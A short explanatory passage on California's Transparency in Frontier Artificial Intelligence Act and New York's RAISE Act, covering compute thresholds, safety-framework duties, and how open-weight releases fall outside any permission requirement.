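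California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they deploy a new frontier model. The law counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so developers who publish weights have the same duties as those who open a hosted service. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

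Neither state requires a developer to get permission before it publishes weights. California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's and about 30 times the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, so a model like R1 would be well below it. In the United States, whether to release the weights of a model that size is still almost entirely the developer's decision.
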